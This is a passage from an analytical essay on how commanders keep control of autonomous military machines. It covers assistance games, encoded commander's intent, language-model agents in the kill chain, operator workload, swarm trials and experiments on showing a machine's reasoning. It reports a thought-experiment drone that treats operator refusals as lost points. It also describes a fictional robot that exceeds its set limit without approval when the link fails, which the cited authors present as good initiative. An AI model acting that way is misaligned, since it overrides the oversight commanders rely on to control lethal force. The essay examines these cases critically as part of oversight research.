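Suppose the machine in the example finds a second site that it could hit cheaply, with civilians nearby. Striking against the operator's wishes would cause 100 units of harm, and the delay from asking would cause 5. With a 16 per cent chance that the operator wants to protect civilians, the expected harm from striking is 16 units, so the machine should ask. If the designers had assumed the more consistent operator, that chance would be only 2 per cent and the expected harm 2 units, so the machine would strike without asking. Whether the machine asks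 would therefore depend on the designers' guess about b, made long before the battle.

Asking doesn't fully avoid the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since an answer is also behaviour and the person may have misunderstood the question. But assuming that people usually mean what they say is much safer than most assumptions about what their actions mean. In practice, the lieutenant's attention and the radio link limit how much the machine can ask.

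Researchers have combined inferring a person's goal with asking about it in what they call assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines these as games in which a person and an assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the two take turns. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal, updates those probabilities after every human action and then chooses its own action.

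The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment was scored by a fixed rule, so its operator's refusals only meant fewer points. In an assistance game, a refusal is evidence that the strike was worth less than the robot had estimated. A robot that remains uncertain about the goal therefore has a reason to accept correction.

The robot still needs a model of how a person's actions relate to their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that the meaning of one action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If the designers get that strategy wrong, the robot will misread the refusal. The formal game also assumes that both players know the starting probabilities, so the person can work out the robot's current estimate and choose an especially informative action, which the lieutenant seems unlikely to manage under fire.

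Earlier studies of assistance games usually had about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds, whereas *AssistanceZero* handles about 10^400. This is impressive computational progress, but it doesn't show which assumptions about people are right. These games also have one person with one goal, while an army has a chain of commanders who may disagree.

### Writing intent in a form a machine can check

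An army could state its goal more precisely instead of leaving the robot to infer it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The paper argues that commanders could direct robots this way too, if someone encodes basic actions, larger activities, constraints and the commander's intent in a form that a machine can act on. It proposes basing the encoding on existing formal vocabularies for teams of people and machines, but does not develop the encoding.

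At the bridge, part of such an encoding might look like this:

| Part of the order | Encoded version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Desired result | No enemy vehicle reaches the village before 06:00 | Whether the bridge must stay usable |
| Constraint | Do not fire if a civilian is within 100 metres | How sure the software must be that nobody there is a civilian |
| Permitted actions | Watch, report, block the road, fire at tanks | What to do about a truck towing a gun |
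| Reporting rule | Ask about any vehicle that fits no category | What to do if nobody answers |

A fairly simple program can check each plan against the constraints before the robot moves, and investigators can later see exactly what the limits were. The drawback is that every line in the right-hand column depends on terms that somebody else has to define and situations that somebody has to foresee.

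Engineers have also tried to encode some of the implicit background. Holder describes a machine-readable format by Gustavsson and colleagues that includes a commander's style, such as willingness to take risks or use force. Allies could then learn that a Nordic unit prefers low levels of violence, even if they don't share that preference. Holder also reports an experiment by Winner and colleagues, who compared statements of intent that prescribed particular plans with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Participants given priorities interpreted the intent more consistently with one another and adapted better. They were people, not machines, but the result seems a good reason to encode the trade-offs a commander would accept, and not just a preferred plan.

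Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional ground robot that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander gives the order aloud, chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The robot repeats the main points back and sets off. When dust makes the robot easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The robot messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the link returns.

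Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show. It's a reasonable choice for an ambulance, where waiting could kill the patient. But the 5 per cent limit, though clear, didn't settle what the robot should do when nobody replied. An armed robot that relaxed a constraint in the same way might kill someone the commander wanted to spare. The case also can't show that robots would interpret intent this well, because it is a story and its writers chose the ending. Hepworth and colleagues still use it to support a more favourable assessment than an earlier study gave, and conclude that commander's intent applies to machines.

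### Orders in plain language

The fictional commander speaks to the robot, so software has to turn the speech into routes and limits. This kind of translation is central to US plans. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) set up the Agent Network project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). The strategy also ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of its users.

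The strategy doesn't mention plain-language orders, but four days later the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator". This is software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a fleet of autonomous vehicles (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped to launch the challenge, wanted people to command machines as they already command soldiers, by stating the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities. He also wanted the human always to understand what the system was doing and why.

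Speech is attractive in combat because soldiers need their hands for their weapons and their eyes for the ground around them. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that voice communication with AI lagged behind text, but that the company Primordial said it had field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators. Breaking Defense also expected that it would be hard to make the orchestrator clever enough to turn a person's words into machine commands. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the programme was still moving forward in November.

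Plain language lets the lieutenant add a purpose that no menu includes, such as "keep the bridge usable because the battalion crosses tonight". A language model may also fill in some of the background that Holder thought robots would lack, since its training text includes a lot about ambulances, bridges and armies. But the lieutenant can't easily tell which parts the model has filled in, or how.

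The January strategy also aims to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which could make this harder. A lieutenant who had learned how one model interprets "delay the enemy" might soon be giving the same order to a different model.

### The argument that software takes over interpretation

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that language-model agents take over decisions that people ought to make. The language model in such an agent interprets a goal, plans the steps, uses other software to carry them out, checks the results and repeats until it judges that it has met the goal. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations. It is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. Davidovic also infers that the Defense Innovation Unit's orchestrator prize involves language models,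 though the unit's announcement doesn't name them.

These agents are useful because they can decide what a commander's order requires. Given an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7", an agent can set its own smaller goals, reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar, and decide when to consult a person. If it has a record of tree shade changing the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it might accept a less confident identification next time, or send another sensor to check, without going back to the operator. Its memory can also lead it to treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the operator, who then can't tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

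Davidovic thinks human judgment must be part of the explanation of why an attack hit one target and not another. One objection is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that those decisions are too far removed from the attack because the agent's plans change. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks it would make too many decisions too quickly for that, so a second AI system would have to supervise it, and that system would have to interpret things too.

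A third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Davidovic compares this arrangement to a prosecutor charging an innocent person because a police officer left the suspect's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor decides to press the charge, but the mistake comes from the officer's selection of evidence. A commander who chooses among options an agent has prepared could be in the same position.

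The comparison is persuasive, but it also counts somewhat against human staff officers, who select evidence and interpret orders too. Shattuck's experiment suggests that they often get the commander's intent wrong, and an agent might well do better. Davidovic's objection would still stand, because it concerns who makes the judgment and who can answer for it, rather than how accurate the judgment is.

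The argument is weaker where it treats all of an agent's rules as open to interpretation. Davidovic notes that even an explicit rule about when to consult a human may need a language model to interpret it. This is true if the rule is in the text the model reads, but a separate program can lock the weapon whenever it is outside a fixed area, without using the model. Davidovic does recommend including components that language models do not interpret.

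An army could therefore combine the two approaches. A language model would translate the lieutenant's spoken order into a formal encoding, the robot would read it back, the lieutenant would correct it, and a simpler program would enforce the limits. Soldiers already do something similar in a backbrief, in which subordinates explain their plan so that the commander can catch misunderstandings. The lieutenant could check much of the robot's interpretation before it acts, but might not notice every mistake. If the read-back doesn't mention whether the bridge must stay usable, and the lieutenant doesn't think of it, the robot may follow the approved order exactly and leave a burning truck in the battalion's way.

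## How time, attention and broken links limit direct control

The robot can read an order back for the lieutenant to correct only if the radio works, they have a minute or two, and the lieutenant isn't busy with something else. In combat, at least one of these conditions often isn't met.

### Attacks that last seconds

Ship crews under missile attack have the least time to react. Their last defence is often Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, the gun reaches only a couple of miles, while the missiles it faces can travel half a mile to a mile per second. At those speeds, a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. Kunstmann (2025), in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes such weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. RTX, the manufacturer, reports in *Last line of defense* that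 a Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile that was seconds from hitting the USS Gravely.

Interceptor missiles reach further but take time to arrive. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts the best range for the Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile, at 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres, or 6 to 25 seconds of flight. If a ship's radar is 20 metres up and an attacking missile skims 5 metres above the waves at 0.8 kilometres a second, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away, 35 seconds before impact. To hit it 6.5 kilometres out, the crew has to fire about 2 seconds after it appears. If they let it come within 1.5 kilometres, they have about 27 seconds to decide, but no time for a second shot. If the missile flew at a third of that speed, they would have nearly a minute to decide even for the longer shot.

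The Sea Sparrow's fire control is automatic, and its crew is there only to intervene. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

Commanders can deal with such short times by setting a rule in advance. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a machine that shoots down an incoming missile by itself once a deadline has passed. It also describes software that takes the initiative while its operator is overloaded and gives it back when the workload returns to normal.

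Under a deadline rule, the weapon fires if its operator doesn't respond in time. This is easier to accept on a warship than for a robot at a road bridge. An object closing on the ship at 800 metres a second is very likely a weapon. A truck approaching the bridge may well belong to a farmer, and the robot can block the road while the lieutenant decides. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong in missile defence, but it doesn't apply to most targets on land.

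### How many machines one person can manage

At the bridge, the lieutenant is more likely to run short of attention than of seconds. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for it:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again, and the operator usually spends most of that time thinking rather than pressing buttons. If a drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others like it in the meantime, and so can handle five in all.

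The lieutenant may also want to know why each drone is doing what it is doing. If that adds 30 seconds to every interaction, the number falls to three.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lieutenant only gives instructions | 120 s | 30 s | 5 |
| The lieutenant also works out each machine's reasons | 120 s | 60 s | 3 |
| The lieutenant doesn't trust the machines and checks twice as often | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |
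| The lieutenant works out the reasons and can then leave each machine twice as long | 240 s | 60 s | 5 |

The bottom two rows matter because neglect time depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They tested their model against the two most common ones and found that those two overestimated how many robots one operator can manage. The wider the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability, the further the real number fell below what that ability would allow. An explanation that corrects the estimate could therefore be worth the time it takes.

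Even the corrected figure is a best case, because several machines may need help at the same time, and each extra machine gives the operator more to remember, which lengthens every interaction. To supervise all eight machines at the bridge, the lieutenant would need each one to manage alone for three and a half minutes between 30-second interactions, or seven minutes between 60-second interactions.

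### One commander and a hundred robots

Armies have since demonstrated much higher numbers than these. A 2007 study cited in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, but operators can now control 100.

The best evidence on how this affects the operator comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of air and ground robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can. By the formula, a person who spends 30 seconds on each interaction could supervise 100 robots only if each robot could manage alone for almost 50 minutes, but these drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.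 The commanders avoided this limit by directing groups. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked the vehicles and planned their routes. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. In one shift, a plan with eight tactics was meant to launch 91 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. About 3 per cent of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, but when important visitors came to watch and the team launched everything at once, the figure for the first 35 minutes was 16 per cent.

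The result is impressive, but a lieutenant shouldn't expect to match it. Both commanders had helped to build the system, and other team members changed the batteries and watched for safety problems. The robots found their targets by reading printed tags, which is far easier than recognising a truck. The researchers couldn't track the commanders' eyes because of the headset, so they estimated the visual part of the workload using a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. They did not test whether the commanders understood why the robots acted as they did.

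One commander described feeling "red lined" after having to pick out simulated drones by hand. The software was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tasks, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander could manage a hundred robots only when the software could be relied on to choose which ones to use.

Newer trials add little evidence about workload in combat. In January 2026, troops in Florida launched four drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, with a single operator in command, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). An official didn't specify whether the drones had used AI, and the report gave no workload figures. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a building inspection. A three-dimensional map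 helped them keep track of the fleet and of who was in control, but they were not working under fire.

### When the link fails

Even an operator with attention to spare needs a working communication link to direct the machine. Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delays to neglect, because in both cases the machine has to carry on without new instructions.

OFFSET's robots communicated over a mobile-phone network and regularly lost contact when they had no clear line to the base station, even though no enemy was jamming them. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and a commander recalled that "we were flying blind". A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in half a minute.

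On a windy day near the end of the exercise, the display stopped updating just as the commander launched the swarm, and some older drones began falling. The commander could not start recalling the rest until about six minutes after the launch. Network and software faults had also taken up attention earlier in the shift, when the commander was overloaded for 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest overload of the exercise.

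Distance also weakens links. RUSI notes that high-definition video from a small drone can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so armies need other drones or ground vehicles to relay the signal, though newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link altogether.

*GURU* (2026) describes DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. In some trials, the aircraft kept operating without communications or satellite positioning. While the link was down, the commander could control them only through the instructions they already had.

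### Hours of watching, then a sudden decision

Too little work also harms performance. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. The lieutenant's job at a quiet bridge is much like this task.

Even an attentive supervisor can struggle to take control. Someone who flies a drone by hand knows where it is, how it is handling and what they were about to do next. A supervisor has to work this out before taking over, often in the few seconds when intervening would still be useful. Supervisors' skills also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation leaves people to handle the situations it cannot, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. For example, a lieutenant who has approved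 200 correct identifications in a row has had little practice at spotting a wrong one.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, expect supervisors to question a machine less as it proves fast and consistent. They call these effects measurable but offer no measurements. OFFSET can't supply them, because none of its estimates of commanders' workload fell low enough to count as underload.

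A quiet watch can also end suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, then asked what colour it was. Small changes in swarm size between clips made little difference, but accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight drones or more. The task was very simple, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. Still, a lieutenant who is watching one drone and suddenly has to deal with eight machines would face a jump about as large as the ones that reduced accuracy.

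### What overloaded people may do

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that keeping a person in every decision will fail in high-intensity war. Sensors and autonomous weapons will present people with decisions faster than they can make them, so a backlog will form. People who fall behind could ask for help, but everyone else will be overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up, so they will improvise.

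Hill and Gerras expect some operators to bundle many small approvals into one large one, and others to defer to the machine, a form of automation bias. Still others may change the settings without permission. At the bridge, a lieutenant tired of pictures of trucks might set the robot to request approval only when it is less than 80 per cent sure. In each case the army could still claim to have a human in the loop, though the machine would be making most of the decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that decide for themselves are probably inevitable.

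This is a forecast, supported mainly by psychology, an analogy to a television comedy about a chocolate factory, and accounts from users of one Israeli system. The OFFSET commanders did bundle, since one command could send dozens of robots, but they did it openly, with tools designed for it. Sharing the work also helped somewhat. When both commanders shared the swarm in the last shift, the one whose workload the team recorded never reached overload, though the other felt busier because they had to coordinate. The argument is stronger where the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defence, than in an attack on fixed targets, where an army can slow down or assign more people.

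### Limits set before launch

Commanders can exercise some control before the machine leaves by limiting where it may attack, how long it may operate, and what types of target it may strike. These limits need no radio link and none of the lieutenant's attention during the fight. They preserve the commander's judgment about a particular place and time. A drone that must land after 20 minutes acts on a situation the lieutenant looked at recently, whereas one that circles all night may encounter people nobody had considered.

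The longer the robot operates, the more likely it is to make a wrongful attack. Suppose it may fire only at tanks, six farm trucks an hour use the road, and the software mistakes one truck in a hundred for a tank. Over 20 minutes two trucks pass, and the chance of a wrongful attack is about 2 per cent. Over 12 hours 72 trucks pass, and the chance rises to just over 50 per cent.

To make this calculation, the lieutenant has to know the error rate at this bridge, in this weather, with these trucks. If the makers trained the software in forests and the bridge is in open country, the software might misidentify one truck in ten, and the risk over 20 minutes would rise to 19 per cent. The same limit would then protect far fewer people. So someone has to understand the machine well enough before launch to know when its test results no longer apply.

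The lieutenant needs to know how the limits can fail. A boundary 200 metres from the bridge works only if the drone can determine its position, which jamming can prevent. A time limit still works under jamming because it needs only a clock. The lieutenant should also know what the drone does when its time runs out, because the enemy might capture it if it lands in a field.

Control through advance planning is also rigid. OFFSET's commanders found prewritten plans easy to run but had no real way to amend them when new threats appeared, so they issued new tactics instead. The plans had checkpoints where the robots waited for the commander's signal before starting the next phase. An army could use such checkpoints in an armed mission, provided that the robots hold fire if no signal arrives.

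Militaries are moving in this direction anyway. A Pentagon solicitation reported by DefenseScoop (2026) asks for swarms that need "minimal operator intervention" but stay under "meaningful human command". The two are compatible if people exercise that command mostly through decisions made before launch. Annett and Giordano see a drawback: authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who answers for the result. At the bridge, the lieutenant might set the area and the time limit but rely on an error rate that a company measured two years earlier somewhere else.

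## Laboratory experiments on showing people the machine's reasoning

Even without knowing the robot's error rate at this bridge, a lieutenant could judge each proposal separately if the screen showed what the robot had detected and how it had classified the truck. Showing an operator a machine's goals, reasoning and expected results while it works is called agent transparency. Psychologists usually test it with software that recommends a plan, sometimes a wrong one, for a volunteer to accept or reject.

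The volunteer can make two mistakes, rejecting good advice (disuse) or accepting bad advice (misuse). Accepting good advice is a hit, and rejecting bad advice is a correct rejection. With an armed robot, the two mistakes have very different consequences. A lieutenant who rejects a good proposal may let an enemy truck through, while one who accepts a bad proposal may kill a farmer.

### The SAT model

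Many of the military experiments follow the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They adapted it from the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives their surroundings, understands what they mean and projects what will happen next. The model sorts what a display can show about a machine into three levels.

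| Level | What the display shows | What the lieutenant might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goals, current state and proposed action | Task: stop enemy vehicles. Proposal: fire at the truck |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Outline and heat match an army truck. No civilian detected within 100 metres |
| 3 | Predicted results, with their uncertainty | 80 per cent chance that the truck is hostile. The wreck would probably block the bridge until morning |

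If the battalion has to cross tonight, the last line is enough reason for the lieutenant to refuse, even if the robot has identified the truck correctly. An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may manage with the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning. They also warn that the extra reading should increase the operator's workload unless the software does some of the operator's calculations.

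They say explicitly that transparency is meant to help people accept more of a machine's good advice and reject more of its bad advice, not to raise trust. A display that reveals an unreliable machine's faults should lower trust. In most of the experiments below, people accepted more of the good advice but did not reject more of the bad.

### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) is planning software for mixed groups of uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had volunteers play the operator. The software offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. In three of the eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's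 intent. This is close to the lieutenant's situation, since the robot may not have information about tonight's crossing. Volunteers chose better when the display showed more information.

Kimberly Stowers and colleagues published another IMPACT experiment in 2020, with 53 students. The software was again right in five missions out of eight. The students made more correct choices as transparency increased, and their workload did not rise significantly. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small increase in workload, which would matter more to someone supervising eight machines than to someone assessing one plan at a time.

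The evidence on showing uncertainty is less consistent. An earlier paper by the same group, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), reports that transparency helped performance, usability and trust, but that displaying uncertainty could reduce usability and trust. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency of five early studies, notes that Mercado's volunteers trusted the software more only when it showed uncertainty. Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result, because people should have some doubts about software that is wrong three times in eight.

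Bhaskara's review found that showing the machine's reasoning generally improved performance. Some studies also added a further layer of information, and in two of them people then did worse.

### Two hundred missions with unreliable advice

The IMPACT experiments had few missions, so they give only a rough idea of how often people catch bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a much longer test, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds in each mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, with a stated weight for each. Rain and other conditions along the route could change these figures.

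Software called the Recommender named one vehicle as Plan A. In a quarter of the missions its choice was wrong, because it had either missed a condition on the route or miscalculated the condition's effect. The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the software gave each factor. The high-transparency display added bar charts of the software's calculations, with a symbol for each condition it had taken into account. If the software had missed rain, for example, there was no rain symbol above the bar, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

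For students who saw no confidence ratings, the average results work out roughly as follows for every 100 missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Good advice rejected | 11 | 7 |
| Bad advice rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Bad advice accepted | 7 | 7 |

The hit rate rose from 85 to 91 per cent. The correct-rejection rate barely changed, at 72 per cent with the simple display and 73 per cent with the detailed one. With more transparency, students also decided about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower.

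Total mistakes fell from about 18 to 14, which is a worthwhile gain if all mistakes are equally bad. But suppose the lieutenant made the same mistakes as a student, and accepting bad advice did 20 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Total harm would then fall only from 151 units to 147. (The students were choosing between two vehicles, not deciding whether to shoot, so this is only an illustration.) A commander who read that transparency "improves accuracy" might well expect it to protect the farmer more than this.

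### Better judgment and a stronger tendency to agree

It seems odd that a display designed to expose mistakes helped people only when there was no decisive mistake to find. Psychologists can look into this by separating a person's ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, written d′) from their general tendency to agree (bias, written c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

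A false alarm here means accepting bad advice. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 85 per cent becomes about 1.04. A higher d′ means better judgment, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept advice.

With the average rates from the experiment, d′ rises from 1.62 to 1.95 as transparency increases, while c moves from −0.23 to −0.36. (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated both for each student and then averaged them, which gives slightly different figures but the same pattern.) The students got better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree. The formulas imply that they would have rejected 77 per cent of the bad advice if this inclination had not changed. They rejected 73 per cent, so the greater inclination to agree cancelled most of the improvement in rejecting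 bad advice.

Trust also rose, from 2.29 to 2.58 on a five-point scale, although the advice was equally reliable with either display. Some of this increase may have been justified, since the students had been rejecting good advice. But trust would also rise if people found detailed charts reassuring whether or not they checked them.

In the practice missions, before they had any advice, the students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. With advice from the low-transparency display, they were about as accurate but decided a couple of seconds faster. The comparison is rough, because students would probably have improved with practice anyway, but it suggests that a recommendation without much explanation did not make these students more accurate.

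### Why confidence ratings did not help

About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft hoped that a low rating would prompt people to study the charts more carefully when the advice was most likely to be wrong.

On average, the ratings made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students agreed with the software more often when it was highly confident and less often when it was not, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the software was wrong, students rejected its advice 74 per cent of the time if it was only somewhat confident and 64 per cent of the time if it was highly confident. The detailed charts did not significantly reduce this gap.

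Relying more on advice that is right 90 per cent of the time makes sense, but it risks making the remaining mistakes harder to catch. The targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests could give high confidence ratings while being wrong about every truck in a desert, and those ratings would make the lieutenant less careful when more care was needed.

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice on ice building up on their aircraft, and those who saw up-to-date confidence ratings were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite, and some reported doing roughly that. Confidence ratings are probably most useful when they identify advice that is nearly always wrong, and an army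 would be unlikely to field software that produced much of it.

### When more transparency means more misuse

In the 2024 study, students accepted about as many bad recommendations with transparency as without it. In an earlier experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people with more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and were worse at telling it from the good, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. In a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, transparency improved people's judgment overall, mostly because they accepted more of the good advice, but it also made them more inclined to agree.

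The effect of transparency seems to depend heavily on the software's track record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people software that was reliable either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. People tend to reject too much good advice from unreliable software, and greater transparency removed this problem. It did not fix their tendency to accept too much bad advice from reliable software, probably because they had stopped checking. A weapon that has passed its tests is more likely to resemble the 90 per cent software, so the lieutenant would tend to accept too much bad advice even with greater transparency.

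Researchers have tried two ways to make people examine the machine's reasoning more closely. One is to remove the recommendation and show only the calculations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students do the vehicle task with and without recommendations. Students were worse at judging whether the information on the screen was accurate when they received a recommendation, which suggests that they examined it less closely. But they chose the right vehicle more often, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

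The other approach is to let people ask for the details. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) expected that students would attend more closely to information they had chosen to see. The students asked for it in 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they made no better use of the advice. Larger deductions from their bonus for mistakes did not make them ask more often.

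These findings may not apply to the lieutenant in the previous section, who is short of attention and time. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency has not offset the harm from a second task or severe time pressure. In another experiment with the vehicle task, transparency helped people with good control of their attention but not people with poor control. A tired lieutenant may be more like the second group.

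### What the pooled results show

When results are this mixed, researchers can pool experiments in a meta-analysis, which estimates the average effect and how much it varies. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable settings. The average effect could still be positive but too uncertain to confirm, or transparency could help with some tasks and harm others.

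According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), another meta-analysis, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), did find that transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium-sized gain in speed, and that it made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from fixed high transparency in their 2025 experiments, but when they combined these with their earlier work on the vehicle task, the gain reappeared, along with faster decisions, lower workload and more trust.

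The disagreement may come partly from the choice of studies and partly from how researchers measure performance. If software is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who accepts everything it recommends will score 90 per cent and never catch a mistake. A display that merely persuades people to agree can therefore raise average accuracy. There is fairly strong evidence that transparency helps people use mostly good advice, but much weaker evidence that it helps them stop a bad attack. Researchers would do better to report correct rejections separately than to combine them with everything else in one score.

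### DARPA's programme on explaining learned models

The Recommender's reasoning was easy to display because it was simple arithmetic that the experimenters had designed. A learned policy has no such list of steps, so engineers have to produce an explanation by another method. That explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually caused the output.

DARPA set up its explainable AI programme, XAI, to develop such methods. It ran from 2017 to 2021, with 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Some teams trained models that were easier to interpret from the start. Others added explanations to neural networks, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result. A third approach was to treat the model as a black box, try many inputs and fit a simpler model that behaved similarly.

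The teams found some exceptions to DARPA's assumption that the most accurate models would usually be the hardest to explain. Training a system to produce explanations as well as answers sometimes improved its accuracy, because this training can give it extra information about the task. The teams also found that different people need different explanations. An engineer looking for a fault in the drone's software may want to see which parts of the network were active, but that would be useless to a lieutenant deciding whether to recall the drone.

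About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised only about 1,900 of them. The other 10,800 or so worked through the experiments on their own, many of them online. The large number of participants is little evidence of how well a trained operator would use an explanation in the field.

The psychology team wanted to build a computational model that could predict how people would respond to an explanation, but produced only a descriptive account. DARPA had planned to compare the teams' systems on common problems, then decided it would learn more from a variety of tasks. By the end, no single method suited everyone, there was no agreed way to measure how good an explanation was, and no system could adapt its explanations to a wide range of users.

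One team found that people trusted a system more when it could take their advice, over and above the effect of explanations. A lieutenant may find this more useful than another chart. It helps to know that the drone left because of a warm object in the trees, but it is better if the lieutenant can also reply that the object is a campfire and have the drone return.

### Reviewing a machine's decisions afterwards

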